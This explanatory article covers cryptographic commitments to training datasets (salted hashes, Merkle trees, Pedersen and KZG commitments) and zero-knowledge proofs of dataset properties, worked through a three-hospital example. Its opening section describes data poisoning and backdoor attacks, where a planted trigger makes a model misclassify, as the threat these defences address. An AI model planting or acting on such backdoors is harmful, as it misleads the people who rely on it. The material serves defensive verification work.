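# Cryptographic Commitments to Training Datasets and Zero-Knowledge Proofs About Them

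## The problem of checking data that no one may see

A cryptographic commitment to a dataset is a short published value that fixes the dataset without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof about that dataset lets one party convince another that the hidden records have some stated property, for instance that there are eight of them or that every age is plausible, without revealing anything else. The two tools are useful when several organisations want to train one model on their combined records but none of them may show its records to the others.

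*Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) describes two such cases that organisations brought to the researchers. A healthcare provider wanted to use data from seven medical organisations to predict flu outbreaks and decide where to send vaccination vans, but privacy regulations kept the seven from sharing patient data. Two large North American banks wanted a better detector of money laundering. Launderers move assets between banks, so a good detector needs records from several banks, but the banks are competitors. *SoK* (2026), a review of cryptographic methods for joint training, cites strict privacy laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and fear of misuse and breaches as general obstacles to sharing data.

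Cryptography offers a way around this problem. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties, each with a private input, compute a joint result while learning nothing about one another's inputs beyond what the result implies. They can use it to train a model on their combined data without showing each other their records.

MPC hides bad data as thoroughly as good data. In ordinary training, someone inspects the records first. If one group has far too many negative entries, such as low credit scores, an analyst can remove some of them before training. Under MPC, no one sees the joint dataset, so no one notices such an imbalance. In *HOLMES*, Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023) interpret the GDPR as making organisations liable for the errors, bias and discrimination of the models they use. On that reading, each party to a joint training run takes on the risk of the others' untested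 data.

Data poisoning means deliberately supplying training data that damages a model or plants a hidden behaviour in it. In the most studied form, the backdoor attack, the attacker makes the model misclassify any input that contains a particular trigger, without changing its behaviour on other inputs. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues argue in *UTrace* (2024) that private joint training raises the danger, because the usual remedies involve cleaning the training data, which cannot be done directly when the data must stay private.

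A stronger MPC protocol does not help much here. The strongest kind, called maliciously secure, protects against parties that break the protocol's rules. Zheng and colleagues designed theirs to withstand collusion among all but one of the parties, but they put poisoning outside its scope because a party can follow every rule and still choose a bad dataset as its input. *SafeNet* (2022) demonstrates working poisoning attacks on neural networks and logistic regression models trained under MPC.

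### Three hospitals and three roles

Suppose that three hospitals, A, B and C, train a model on patient records. Each record has four fields: age, sex, a laboratory value and a diagnosis. Hospital B contributes eight records, with ages 34, 47, 51, 58, 62, 66, 71 and 75. (Zheng and colleagues expected hundreds of thousands of records or more from each party. Eight are few enough to follow by hand.)

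These eight records could have several problems. A clerk at hospital B may have entered the laboratory values in the wrong unit. The youngest patient is 34, so a model meant for all ages would learn nothing about children from hospital B. Someone at the hospital may also have changed a few diagnoses on purpose. Hospitals A and C are not allowed to read the table, but if they could, they would spot at least the first two problems within minutes.

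Three roles recur in these arrangements. A contributor supplies a hidden dataset, a trainer produces the model from the contributed data, and an auditor checks the proofs. The trainer may be a company or a group of organisations, as when the three hospitals train jointly under MPC. One organisation can hold several roles. Hospital A, for example, contributes data and also audits hospital B. A regulator or one of the model's customers can also be an auditor.

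Nearly every party has reason to distrust the others. The banks told Zheng and colleagues that they were not comfortable relying on the good behaviour of competitors, and the researchers concluded that each organisation should have to trust only itself. Chang and colleagues likewise allow for all but one of the parties colluding and cheating. A contributor also has reason to keep its records from an outside trainer, which could copy them.

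Auditors in turn distrust the trainer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that lets a trainer prove how well a secret language model performs on test text chosen by the auditor. The paper assumes that the trainer will swap in a different model or lie about the score if that gets a false claim accepted. It assumes that the auditor will follow the checking procedure and report the verdict correctly, but will try to reconstruct the model and the training data from the messages they exchange.

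The assumption that an auditor's verdict is honest may not hold for commercial audits. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Policharla (2024) observes that auditors have typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit, and that companies would be unwilling to show their data and models even to them. Customers therefore have some reason to want a proof they can check without relying on the auditor's word.

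### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Hospital B first runs its eight records through a commitment algorithm and publishes the short value it produces. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties this value must have. It must be hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the records. It must also be binding, which means hospital B cannot later "open" the commitment (reveal the data behind it) to any records but the original ones. The commitment is roughly like a sealed envelope left on a table, but with zero-knowledge proofs hospital B may never need to open it.

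If hospital B knew in advance which tests the others would run, it could adjust its records to pass them. Chang and colleagues therefore make every party load its dataset before learning the tests. A party that dislikes the tests and drops out, pretending that its network has failed, has to come back with the same data.

After that come the proofs. In a zero-knowledge proof one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement about secret data is true. ZKProof (2022), the reference document of a standardisation effort for these proofs, requires three properties:

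- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, a verifier who follows the protocol will not accept it, whatever the prover tries. In practice a cheating prover keeps a negligible chance of success, too small to be worth an attempt.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns that the statement is true and learns nothing else about the secret.

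Zero knowledge limits what the proof reveals, but the statement being proved can itself reveal private information. If hospital B proves that the mean age of its patients is 58, hospitals A and C learn that mean. Even a pass or fail result leaks one bit, as Chang and colleagues note, so a contributor has to consider which tests it agrees to take.

Cryptographers call the secret data the witness and the public information the instance. NIST, the US standards agency, illustrates the difference with RSA, a widely used system of digital keys. The instance is a large public number *N*, the statement is that *N* is a valid signing key, and the witness is a pair of secret primes that multiply to *N* and meet some further conditions. For hospital B, the instance is its published commitment and the details of the claim, and the witness is the eight records plus anything else needed to open the commitment.

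To prove a statement, the prover first has to put it into a form that a proof system can handle, usually a circuit. A circuit is the statement written as additions and multiplications over a finite field, which for most purposes means the whole numbers from 0 up to some large prime, with results that wrap around when they reach it. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, fit the idea into one equation. The circuit *C* is public, the prover holds a witness *w*, and the proof convinces the verifier that

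*C*(*w*) = 1.

Suppose hospital B claims that its mean age is 58, which means that its eight ages add up to 464. A circuit can compute the total with seven additions and output 1 if it is 464. But hospital B could satisfy this circuit with any eight numbers that sum to 464. To tie the proof to the committed data, the circuit must also check that the eight ages come from records that open the published commitment. Some claims are harder to write as a circuit. "No patient is older than 120" is a comparison, and somebody has to rebuild it out of additions and multiplications before hospital B can prove it.

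Proof systems come in two broad types, and the choice between them affects who can check what. An interactive proof here means a live exchange between the prover and one verifier. Hospital B would need separate sessions with hospitals A and C. A regulator who wanted to check a year later would need another session, and hospital B would have to be available and willing to take part.

A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a single short message that Hospital B computes once and publishes, and that anyone can then check quickly. It is called an "argument" because its soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power. A short proof does not necessarily keep the data secret. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that many blockchain systems use SNARKs only for their shortness, on transactions that are already public.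 Patient records require a zk-SNARK, which also hides the witness.

The SNARK reduces the verifier's work but tends to increase the prover's. Policharla judges the prover's work too great for a circuit as large as a whole training run, and Chang and colleagues choose interactive proofs to reduce it. Interactive proofs look like the natural choice for three hospitals that are all online and only need to convince one another, but they suit a public regulator or thousands of customers much less well.

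Hardware offers an alternative. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, defines an enclave as a memory and processor environment isolated from every other process on the same machine. Code can therefore run there on data that the machine's operator cannot read. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which code the enclave is running, and a hospital can check that statement before it sends any records.

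### Three separate questions

An auditor who receives hospital B's proof wants to know three things.

1. Is the statement true of the committed data?
2. Were the committed data the ones used in training?
3. Are the data any good?

A property proof is a zero-knowledge proof that a committed dataset has a stated property. It addresses whether the statement is true but doesn't help answer the other two questions. If the proof system is sound and the circuit expresses the claim correctly, the auditor can be about as sure as cryptography allows that hospital B's committed ages add up to 464.

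Hospital B could commit to its eight genuine records, prove everything that A and C ask about them, and then feed eight different records into the joint training computation. The proofs would remain valid because they concern only the committed records. Policharla therefore treats "the dataset has these statistical properties" and "the model was trained on this dataset" as separate claims that each need a proof. Balan and colleagues found the same gap across the field. As of 2025, researchers had proofs for individual steps in making a model, but nobody had joined them from end to end. Closing the gap requires something more, such as a check that the same data went into the proof and the MPC, or a proof of training. Under the definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), a prover can pass a proof of training only by knowing a committed dataset and a model that the stated algorithm produces from it.

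Quality is harder to check, because hospital B could have made the patients up. Eight invented people with the right ages would yield the same total and an equally valid proof. In ZKProof's example of proving that one is an adult, the prover's secret consists of a birth date and a certificate, signed by a trusted authority, that ties the date to the person. Without the certificate, anybody could pick a convenient date. A bare commitment includes no such certificate, so it doesn't tie hospital B's records to people who were ever in its wards.

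A proof of training does not close this gap either. Tan and colleagues assume that the committed dataset is authentic and do not consider forged datasets, and they describe this as the normal assumption in work on proofs of training. A proof of training can therefore be valid even if the model was trained on poisoned records.

Signatures from a trusted source would narrow the problem but not solve it, because authentic records can be wrong. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather site. A system can guarantee that a report of rain in New York came from that site, but not that it rained, though a reliable source is often strong evidence. Similarly, a miscalibrated laboratory machine would put valid signatures on wrong readings.

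Whether data is good also depends on its use. Hospital B's records of eight adults might be excellent for a model of heart disease in middle age but nearly worthless for one used on a children's ward. Someone has to decide which properties the records should have before anyone can prove that they have them. Chang and colleagues leave that decision to the parties, and know of no systematic way to work out which tests a given application needs, even when everyone can see the data.

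## Committing to a dataset before training

The simplest way to commit to a dataset is to hash it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, commonly 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same value. Berghoff (2020), of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. The developer hashes every training item, combines the hashes with the training settings, the order of the items and the network's starting weights, and signs the result. A verifier can later repeat the training from the same materials and check that it produces the same network.

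Berghoff's scheme has no zero-knowledge proofs, so the verifier has to see at least some of the training data. Later designs keep the commitment and replace the disclosure with proofs. This affects which kind of commitment works best, because some kinds are much easier to prove things about than others.

### Writing the records in exactly one way

Hospital B must choose an exact format for its records before hashing them. A doctor reads 6.2, 6.20 and 6,2 as the same laboratory value, but each gives a different hash. The format must also make clear where each field ends. If hospital B runs its fields together, an age of 7 followed by a value of 12 and an age of 71 followed by a value of 2 both become "712". Hospital B could then open the same commitment to either record without attacking the hash function.

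The three hospitals therefore need a canonical encoding, a rule that gives each record exactly one written form. It fixes the order of the fields, the units, the number of decimal places, the list of diagnosis codes and the symbol for a missing value. Since circuits work over a finite field, the encoding also has to turn every entry into a whole number, so 6.2 might become 62.

The encoding matters most when someone has to detect that two parties hold the same record. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) describes a protocol for a bank that suspects a company of training on its customers' records. The bank and the company commit to their records separately, and an auditor looks for matching commitments. If the two rounded an income figure differently, the auditor would miss the match.

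### A salted hash, and why the salt matters

Hospital B can now join its encoded file to a salt, a long random string that it keeps secret, and publish the hash of the two together. This needs no trusted setup, in which somebody has to generate secret parameters honestly beforehand. To open the commitment, hospital B gives the auditor the file and the salt, and the auditor checks that they hash to the published value. But hospital B can't open the commitment for only some of its eight records. It can instead keep the file private and prove statements about it in zero knowledge, but then the circuit has to recompute the hash, which takes a lot of computation.

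The salt may look like a detail, but without it the commitment may not hide anything. Suppose that hospital B published a plain hash of each record. There are 121 possible ages from 0 to 120 and two entries for sex. Say that the laboratory value runs from 0.0 to 99.9 in steps of 0.1, which gives 1,000 values, and that the diagnosis comes from a list of 500. The number of possible records is

121 × 2 × 1,000 × 500 = 121,000,000.

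A computer that tries a million hashes a second can try every possibility in about two minutes. The attacker needs only one pass for the whole table, since they can compare each trial hash with all eight published ones. A neighbour who already knows a patient's age, sex and diagnosis has only 1,000 values to try.

A single plain hash of the whole file makes the records much harder to guess, because there are about 5 × 10⁶⁴ possible files of eight records. But someone who knows seven of the records again has only 121 million possibilities to try for the eighth, and anyone who obtains a leaked copy of the file can use the hash to confirm that it is genuine.

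With a random 32-byte salt, the attacker would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues salt the hash of a secret model's weights for the same reason in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). If hospital B hashes its records one by one, each record needs its own salt. With a shared salt, opening one record would reveal the salt and expose the other seven to guessing, and two identical records would have visibly identical hashes.

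Berghoff's design stores unsalted hashes of the training items and gives them to the verifier. This is tolerable for photographs, because there are far too many possible photographs for the verifier to hash and compare. If the items were records with four short fields, the verifier could recover most of the table by hashing every possible record.

### A Merkle tree over eight records

A Merkle tree, or hash tree, lets hospital B open one record and keep the rest closed. Hospital B hashes each of its eight records with a separate salt, which gives eight leaf hashes, *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then hashes these in pairs to get four values, hashes the four in pairs to get two, and hashes the two together to get a single value called the root. The whole tree takes fifteen hashes, and hospital B publishes only the root.

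Suppose that hospital A asks to see record 5, the 62-year-old. Hospital B sends the record, its salt and three sibling hashes: *h*₆, *h*₇₈ (the hash of *h*₇ and *h*₈) and *h*₁₂₃₄ (the top of the left half of the tree). Writing *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings, hospital A computes:

1. *h*₅ = *H*(record 5 ‖ salt 5)
2. *h*₅₆ = *H*(*h*₅ ‖ *h*₆)
3. *h*₅₆₇₈ = *H*(*h*₅₆ ‖ *h*₇₈)
4. root = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

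If the last value equals the published root, record 5 was in fifth place when hospital B committed. To pass off a different record, hospital B would have to find two inputs with the same hash. Hospital A also learns the record's position and, from the number of levels, roughly how large the dataset is. It receives *h*₆ too, the hash of a single patient's record, and without salts it could identify that patient in two minutes.

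The size of an opening grows slowly with the size of the dataset. Opening one record in a million takes 20 sibling hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Berghoff also considers trees in which each node has four children. These save about a third of the storage but require three siblings at every level, so opening one record in a million would take 30 hashes.

Merkle trees need no trusted setup. They work well for spot checks on single records. With the path hidden inside a zero-knowledge proof, they also work well for checking that a record belongs to an approved corpus. They are less convenient for a claim about the whole dataset, such as "the mean age is 58", because the circuit has to rebuild the entire tree before it can add up the ages.

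### Pedersen commitments

The scheme that Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, introduced for sharing secrets makes sums easy. It uses a group, which here means a set of elements that one can multiply together, of large prime order *q*. Raising an element *g* to the power *x* is quick, but recovering *x* from *g* and *g*ˣ is infeasible. This is the discrete logarithm problem. To commit to a number *m*, such as a patient's age, hospital B picks a random number *r* and publishes

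*C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ,

where *g* and *h* are two public elements. To open the commitment it reveals *m* and *r*.

The commitment hides *m* completely. For every possible age there is exactly one *r* that would have produced the same *C*, so even unlimited computing power can't tell an age of 62 from one of 26. It binds hospital B as long as nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*. Suppose that hospital B could open *C* both as (*m*, *r*) and as (*m*′, *r*′). It could then compute

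log *h* = (*m* − *m*′) / (*r*′ − *r*) mod *q*,

with the logarithm taken to base *g*, and would have solved the discrete logarithm problem. Pedersen lets either a trusted centre choose *g* and *h* or the participants choose them through a joint coin-flipping protocol. The three hospitals can therefore do it themselves.

This balance of guarantees suits medical data. If someone thirty years from now builds a machine that solves discrete logarithms, a hospital with access to it could cheat on openings from then on, but nobody could extract patient records from the old commitments. Publishing *g*ᵐ without the random factor does the opposite. It binds hospital B unconditionally, but anyone can find the age by trying all 121 possibilities. No commitment can both hide the age and bind the hospital unconditionally, because if every age remains possible, a hospital with unlimited computing power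 can work out how to open the commitment to any of them.

Multiplying two Pedersen commitments adds their contents:

*g*⁶²*h*ʳ⁵ · *g*⁶⁶*h*ʳ⁶ = *g*¹²⁸*h*ʳ⁵⁺ʳ⁶,

where r5 and r6 are the random numbers for records 5 and 6. If hospital B has published a commitment to each of its eight ages, hospital A can multiply all eight. Hospital B then reveals the total, 464, and the sum of its random numbers, and hospital A checks that they open the product. Hospital A now knows that the committed ages add up to 464, and so average 58, without seeing any of them and without a circuit. But the exponents wrap around at *q*, so an impossible age such as −40 could sit unnoticed inside a plausible total. Hospital B still has to prove separately that each age lies in an allowed range.

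Pedersen also points out that the committer can show that two commitments contain the same number by revealing the difference between the random numbers used to make them. Variations on this idea help link proofs to the training computation.

The main drawback is size, because each field of each record has its own commitment. Eight records with four fields each need 32 commitments. A group element takes 48 bytes on the elliptic curve that Sharma uses, so a million such records would need 192 megabytes of commitments. Hospital B can reduce the total by giving each entry of a row or column its own public element and multiplying the results into one commitment, but it then has to open the whole row or column or prove something about it.

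### Columns as polynomials

Polynomial commitments combine a short published value with short openings. *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, 2010) introduced the construction now known as KZG, which relies on the fact that any list of numbers can be turned into a polynomial. Just as two points determine a line, hospital B's eight ages determine exactly one polynomial *f* of degree at most 7 with *f*(1) = 34, *f*(2) = 47 and so on up to *f*(8) = 75.

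The commitment is *C* = *g*^*f*(*τ*), where *τ* is a number that nobody knows. Hospital B can still compute *C* by using the coefficients of *f* to combine *g*, *g*^*τ*, *g*^(*τ*²) and further powers, which a setup procedure has published.

To open the fifth age, hospital B uses some school algebra. If *f*(5) = 62, then *f*(*X*) − 62 is zero at *X* = 5, so it divides exactly by *X* − 5 and gives another polynomial, *q*(*X*). If *f*(5) were anything else, the division would leave a remainder. Hospital B sends the value 62 and the proof *g*^*q*(*τ*). The auditor then checks that

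*f*(*τ*) − 62 = *q*(*τ*) · (*τ* − 5)

without knowing *τ*, using a pairing, an operation that lets one check a multiplication between hidden exponents. The commitment and the proof are one group element each, whether the column has eight entries or a million. Sharma measured a verification time of about one millisecond at every size tested. Kate and colleagues also show how to open several positions at once with a single proof element.

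The secret *τ* must be destroyed after the setup, because anyone who knew it could open a commitment to any value. Usually, many people generate the parameters together, so that *τ* stays unknown as long as at least one of them destroys their share. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rely on an existing setup with more than 75 participants. The online notes *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* explain that anyone can update existing parameters by mixing in their own random number. Hospital C could do this before the others commit and then would not have to trust any earlier participant. A customer who arrives two years later, after the commitments are made, could not. Inner-product arguments need no secret, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues preferred KZG because its proofs are smaller.

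Like an unsalted hash, plain KZG contains no randomness, so anyone can test a guess at the column by committing to it and comparing the results. To prevent this, Kate and colleagues propose adding either one random entry to the list, in effect a meaningless ninth patient, or a second, random polynomial with its own base *h*, as in a Pedersen commitment.

### Checking a whole column at one random point

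Besides keeping openings short, polynomials let a proof system reduce a claim about every record to a claim about a polynomial's value at a single point, which the prover then opens. This works because two different polynomials of degree at most 7 can agree at no more than seven points, and the field that Sharma uses has about 2²⁵⁵ elements. If two columns of eight ages differ anywhere, their polynomials will almost certainly differ at a randomly chosen point.

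Many proofs of this sort use multilinear polynomials, which have several variables but no powers above the first. Hospital B numbers its eight positions in binary, from 000 to 111, and uses one variable for each digit. Record 5 has the label 100, so *f*(1, 0, 0) = 62. To evaluate *f* anywhere else, hospital B folds the list in half once for each variable. Take the point (3, 2, 5), with small numbers so that the arithmetic stays readable:

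- The first fold combines the first and second halves of the list using weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3. The ages 34 and 62 become −68 + 186 = 118, and the whole list becomes 118, 104, 111, 109.
- The second fold uses weights −1 and 2 and gives 104, 114.
- The third fold uses weights −4 and 5 and gives 154.

If hospital B changed the age in record 5 from 62 to 63, the result would be 166 instead of 154. The auditor must pick the point after hospital B commits, because if the hospital knew the point in advance, it could prepare a false column that gives the right value there. The result combines all eight ages, and enough such results would reveal them, so zero-knowledge protocols add random masks.

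The multilinear version of KZG also publishes one group element per column. An opening contains one group element per variable, so three for hospital B and 20 for a million records. Its advantage is that it fits the sumcheck protocol, a widely used way to prove a sum over all records by handling one variable per round. Proofs of training consist largely of such sums, so multilinear KZG is a natural choice for them.

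| Method | What hospital B publishes | What it reveals to open record 5 | Trusted setup | Proofs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hash of the file | One hash | The whole file and the salt | No | Full disclosure to a regulator; proofs about small files |
| Merkle tree | One root hash | The record, its salt and position, and three sibling hashes | No | Spot checks; membership in an approved corpus |
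| Pedersen | One group element per value | The four values and their random numbers | No, if the hospitals draw *g* and *h* jointly | Sums and ranges |
| KZG | One group element per column | Four values, with one proof element per column | Yes | Claims about whole columns |
| Multilinear KZG | One group element per column | Four values, with three proof elements per column | Yes | Sums over all records; proofs of training |

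### Rows or columns

Hospital B's dataset is a table, which it can commit to by row, with one commitment per patient, or by column, with one per field. Committing by column suits statistics and training, which mostly process one column at a time, but committing by row makes it easier to answer questions about a particular patient, such as whether a record appears in some other list.

In Sharma's protocol, the trainer publishes a multilinear KZG commitment to each column of the table, to prove that the training steps were correct, and a plain KZG commitment to each row, so that the auditor can look for the bank's customers. The protocol doesn't ensure that the two sets of commitments describe the same table. Sharma assumes that they do and calls proving this the most important next step.

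The row commitments also show how hiding and matching can conflict. The bank and the trainer get the same commitment for the same customer only if neither adds randomness, but without randomness anyone can guess a record and check it against the commitment. Sharma considers such guessing infeasible for detailed numerical records but a real concern for fields with few possible values. Hospital B's records have only 121 million possibilities, so guessing is a concern for them. The protocol's zero-knowledge guarantee doesn't prevent it, because the guarantee covers the proofs but not the published commitments.

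### Adding and withdrawing records

Hospital datasets change as patients arrive, clerks correct errors, and some people withdraw their consent. Because a commitment can't change, each new version of the dataset needs its own, and the auditor will want to know how that version differs from the previous one.

With a Merkle tree, hospital B needs to compute only a new leaf and the three hashes above it to correct record 5, and then it publishes the new root. It can then give hospital A the old leaf hash, the new leaf hash and the same three sibling hashes as before. Hospital A checks that the siblings give the old root when combined with the old leaf hash and the new root when combined with the new one, so it can be sure that only position 5 changed. To withdraw a record, hospital B replaces it with an agreed blank. To leave room for new patients, it can start with a tree of sixteen places,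 eight of them blank.

KZG commitments are additive, like Pedersen commitments. To correct the fifth entry in its column, Hospital B can multiply the old commitment by a commitment to a polynomial that is zero at every position except the fifth. The setup parameters limit the column's length. Sharma's test parameters had 256 elements, so the training set could have at most 256 records.

Withdrawal is harder to handle because Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, but nobody can erase a value from a public ledger. With a salted or randomised commitment, hospital B can delete the record and its salt, which leaves only a meaningless number on the ledger. But hospital B then can't prove anything new that depends on that record, such as the mean age in the old version of the dataset. Berghoff assumes that the developer keeps all the training data. Hospitals can't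 assume that, so it is safer for them to finish and store any proofs they might need before they delete anything. Updating the commitment also doesn't change a model that was already trained on the withdrawn record.

### Commit first, reveal the tests later

A commitment helps against cheating only if it comes at the right moment. Starting from the rule of Chang and colleagues that data come before tests, the three hospitals could follow this sequence:

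1. The hospitals agree on an encoding and a commitment method, and run a setup if they need one.
2. Each hospital signs and publishes one commitment.
3. A public ledger or timestamping service records the time.
4. The hospitals reveal their tests, and a source that none of them controls produces a random seed.
5. Each hospital proves that its committed data pass.

The signature and timestamp establish who made the commitment and when. Sharma has the trainer post its commitments to a public ledger before the first training step, so that the trainer can't swap the data after seeing how the model behaves.

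The seed matters because many checks involve chance. Suppose that hospital A wants to open two of hospital B's eight records and compare them with paper files. If hospital B knows which two, it can falsify the other six without being caught. If the seed picks them, a single false record still has a 75% chance of escaping detection. Berghoff calculates a similar risk for checks on segments of a training run. If an attacker tampers with five of 2,500 segments, a verifier who samples 50 will miss the tampering about 90% of the time. Random checks are good at catching widespread tampering but often miss a few altered records.

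In the scheme by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the trainer posts its commitments to the individual records in sorted order, and timestamped random bits from a public source then determine the order of the records in training. This prevents the trainer from planting hidden behaviour in the model just by arranging genuine data in a particular order.

They also describe replacing the public source with the root of a Merkle tree over the committed data, which then serves as the random bits. This would be risky for spot checks, because hospital B can get a new root, and so a new seed, by changing one salt. If a falsified dataset would pass one random check in a hundred, hospital B needs about a hundred attempts to find a seed that passes, and a computer can make them almost instantly before the hospital publishes. An outside source that releases its random bits only after the timestamp prevents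 this.

Keeping the tests secret until step 4 probably adds less than it seems to, because any hospital can guess that someone will check for ages above 120. Secrecy does protect the exact thresholds and reference distributions, which a contributor would need to know to adjust its data just enough to pass.

### Choosing the data before committing

Hospital B can still change its table however it likes before step 2. It could leave out the patients who had complications, or prepare ten versions, train a small model on each and commit to the one that suits it best. The commitment fixes the version hospital B chose but doesn't reveal whether there were others.

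A cruder trick is to publish ten commitments under different names and later acknowledge only the one that passes. If each version had a one-in-ten chance of passing, at least one would pass about 65% of the time. The hospitals can stop this by listing the contributors by name in advance and accepting only one commitment from each.

Committing to a dataset before training doesn't keep out fabricated patient records either. Both Berghoff and Waiwitlikhit et al. warn that their schemes do not stop manipulated data.

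Committing earlier would leave less opportunity to fabricate data. Berghoff suggests extending the same protection back to the collection and preparation of the data. If hospital B had published a root every night as its doctors entered new records, long before anyone proposed a joint model, it would have had to start fabricating patient records before it knew how they would be used.

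## Proving size, format and allowed values

The simplest property proofs concern the form of the data: how many records there are, whether any record repeats, and whether every entry is one that its field allows. Most rely on the fact that checking an answer usually takes less computation than finding it. Hospital B finds the answer on its own computers and adds numbers to its witness that help verify the answer, so the circuit only has to check them.

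*Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024), a system for proving facts about secret text, illustrates this with division. A circuit that computes 1/*x* from additions and multiplications needs more steps the larger the field is. But if the prover supplies a number *y*, the circuit only has to check that *x* · *y* = 1. The same equation proves that *x* is not zero, since zero has no inverse. If the encoding writes a missing laboratory value as *m*, Hospital B can show that no value is missing by supplying an inverse of *x* − *m* for every value *x* in the column.

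### Counting the real records

Suppose that hospital B committed to a tree with sixteen places and left eight of them blank. The root doesn't reveal how many of the places hold patients. To prove the number, hospital B adds a column of flags to the table, with *f* = 1 for a real record and *f* = 0 for a blank one. The circuit then checks four things:

1. In every row *f*(1 − *f*) = 0, so each flag is either 0 or 1.
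2. In every row (1 − *f*) · age = 0, and likewise for the other three fields, so a row with flag 0 contains only zeros.
3. Every row with flag 1 passes the tests for a real record.
4. The flags add up to 8.

Without the third check, hospital B could flag its blank rows as patients. Even with that check, a row of zeros might be accepted as the record of a newborn with a laboratory value of zero. The hospitals can prevent this by numbering the diagnoses from 1, so that no real record is all zeros. The training computation also has to use the same flags, or it will treat the eight blank rows as patients.

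If Hospital B doesn't want to reveal its exact number of records, it can prove that it has at least five by showing that the total minus five isn't negative. Angel and colleagues similarly use padding to hide the length of a secret document, such as a password, with almost no extra work for the prover.

A record count is a poor measure of how much distinct data a dataset contains. Hospital B could copy one patient's record into all eight rows and still prove that it has eight records.

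### Proving that no record repeats

To rule out copies, hospital B packs each record into a single number, its key. The record of a 62-year-old with sex code 1, a laboratory value of 6.2 and diagnosis 217 becomes 0621062217. The circuit could compare every key with every other key, but that would take 28 comparisons for eight records and about 500 billion for a million.

This takes much less computation if the keys are sorted, because equal keys end up next to each other. Hospital B sorts the keys itself and commits to the sorted list as well. The circuit checks that each key in the sorted list is larger than the one before, which takes one comparison per neighbouring pair.

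Hospital B must also prove that the sorted list contains the same keys as the table, and it does this with a permutation check. Take three short keys, 9, 2 and 5, and their sorted copy, 2, 5 and 9. The auditor picks a number, say 12, and the circuit subtracts each key from it and multiplies the results:

(12 − 9)(12 − 2)(12 − 5) = 210 and (12 − 2)(12 − 5)(12 − 9) = 210.

The order of the factors doesn't matter, so a true copy always gives the same product. Now suppose that the table contains 5, 9 and 5. An honest sorted copy, 5, 5, 9, fails because the second key isn't larger than the first. If hospital B submits 5, 7, 9 instead, the products are 147 and 105, and the permutation check fails. As with the column checks, a false copy almost never passes if the auditor picks the number at random after hospital B has committed to both lists. (Blank rows would count as repeats of one another, so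 each needs its own unused key.)

A proof that all records are distinct does not rule out near-copies. Hospital B could copy a patient's record, change the laboratory value from 6.2 to 6.3, and still pass. An honest hospital can also fail, because there are only 121 million possible records. With 100,000 patients, it should expect about 41 pairs of identical records by chance, even if every possible record were equally likely. Adding a patient number to each record and requiring the numbers to be distinct prevents these failures. It also stops an honest hospital from counting a patient twice, but a dishonest hospital can make up patient numbers.

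### Ranges

A finite field has no negative numbers and no built-in ordering, so proving that "no patient is older than 120" takes some work. Chang and colleagues prove that *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *b* by showing that neither *x* − *a* nor *b* − *x* is negative. For an age between 0 and 120, the two differences are *x* − 0 and 120 − *x*. Hospital B shows that each fits in seven bits, so it lies between 0 and 127.

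Take the patient aged 47. The differences are 47 and 73, which in binary are

47 = 0101111 and 73 = 1001001.

Hospital B adds these fourteen digits to its witness. For each digit *d*, the circuit checks that *d*(1 − *d*) = 0, which is true only if *d* is 0 or 1. It then checks that each number's seven digits, weighted by 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to that number. This is called bit decomposition. The auditor learns that both numbers fit in seven bits but doesn't see the digits.

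Now suppose that a clerk typed −3. Chang and colleagues work modulo the prime 2⁶² − 2¹⁶ + 1, so −3 wraps around to

4,611,686,018,427,322,366.

This number needs 62 binary digits. Hospital B can't write it with seven, whatever digits it tries, so it can't produce a valid proof.

The circuit has to check both differences. For the age −3, the second difference is 120 − (−3) = 123, which fits in seven bits, so only the check on the first difference fails. For the age 125, the first difference fits, but the second is −5, which wraps around. The circuit also has to fix the number of bits, because −3 would pass if it accepted 62 bits instead of seven.

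The same method works for laboratory values once the encoding has turned them into whole numbers. The range from 0.0 to 99.9 becomes 0 to 999, and each difference gets ten bits. Range proofs also provide the separate check that the Pedersen method needs to prove a mean age.

### Allowed categories

Some fields have a list of allowed entries instead of a range. If sex is coded as 0 or 1, the circuit can check the entry with the equation *x*(1 − *x*) = 0. For a diagnosis from a list coded 1 to 500, the circuit could multiply the 500 differences (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)...(*x* − 500) and check that the product is zero. That takes 499 multiplications per record.

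One-hot encoding replaces the code with a row of zeros and a single 1. With only four diagnoses, code 3 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). The circuit checks that each entry is 0 or 1, that the entries add up to 1, and that the position of the 1 matches the code:

1 · 0 + 2 · 0 + 3 · 1 + 4 · 0 = 3.

This doesn't reduce the work for a long list, since each record needs 500 entries to cover 500 diagnoses. But adding up the rows gives the number of patients with each diagnosis, and Chang and colleagues use this method to prove histograms.

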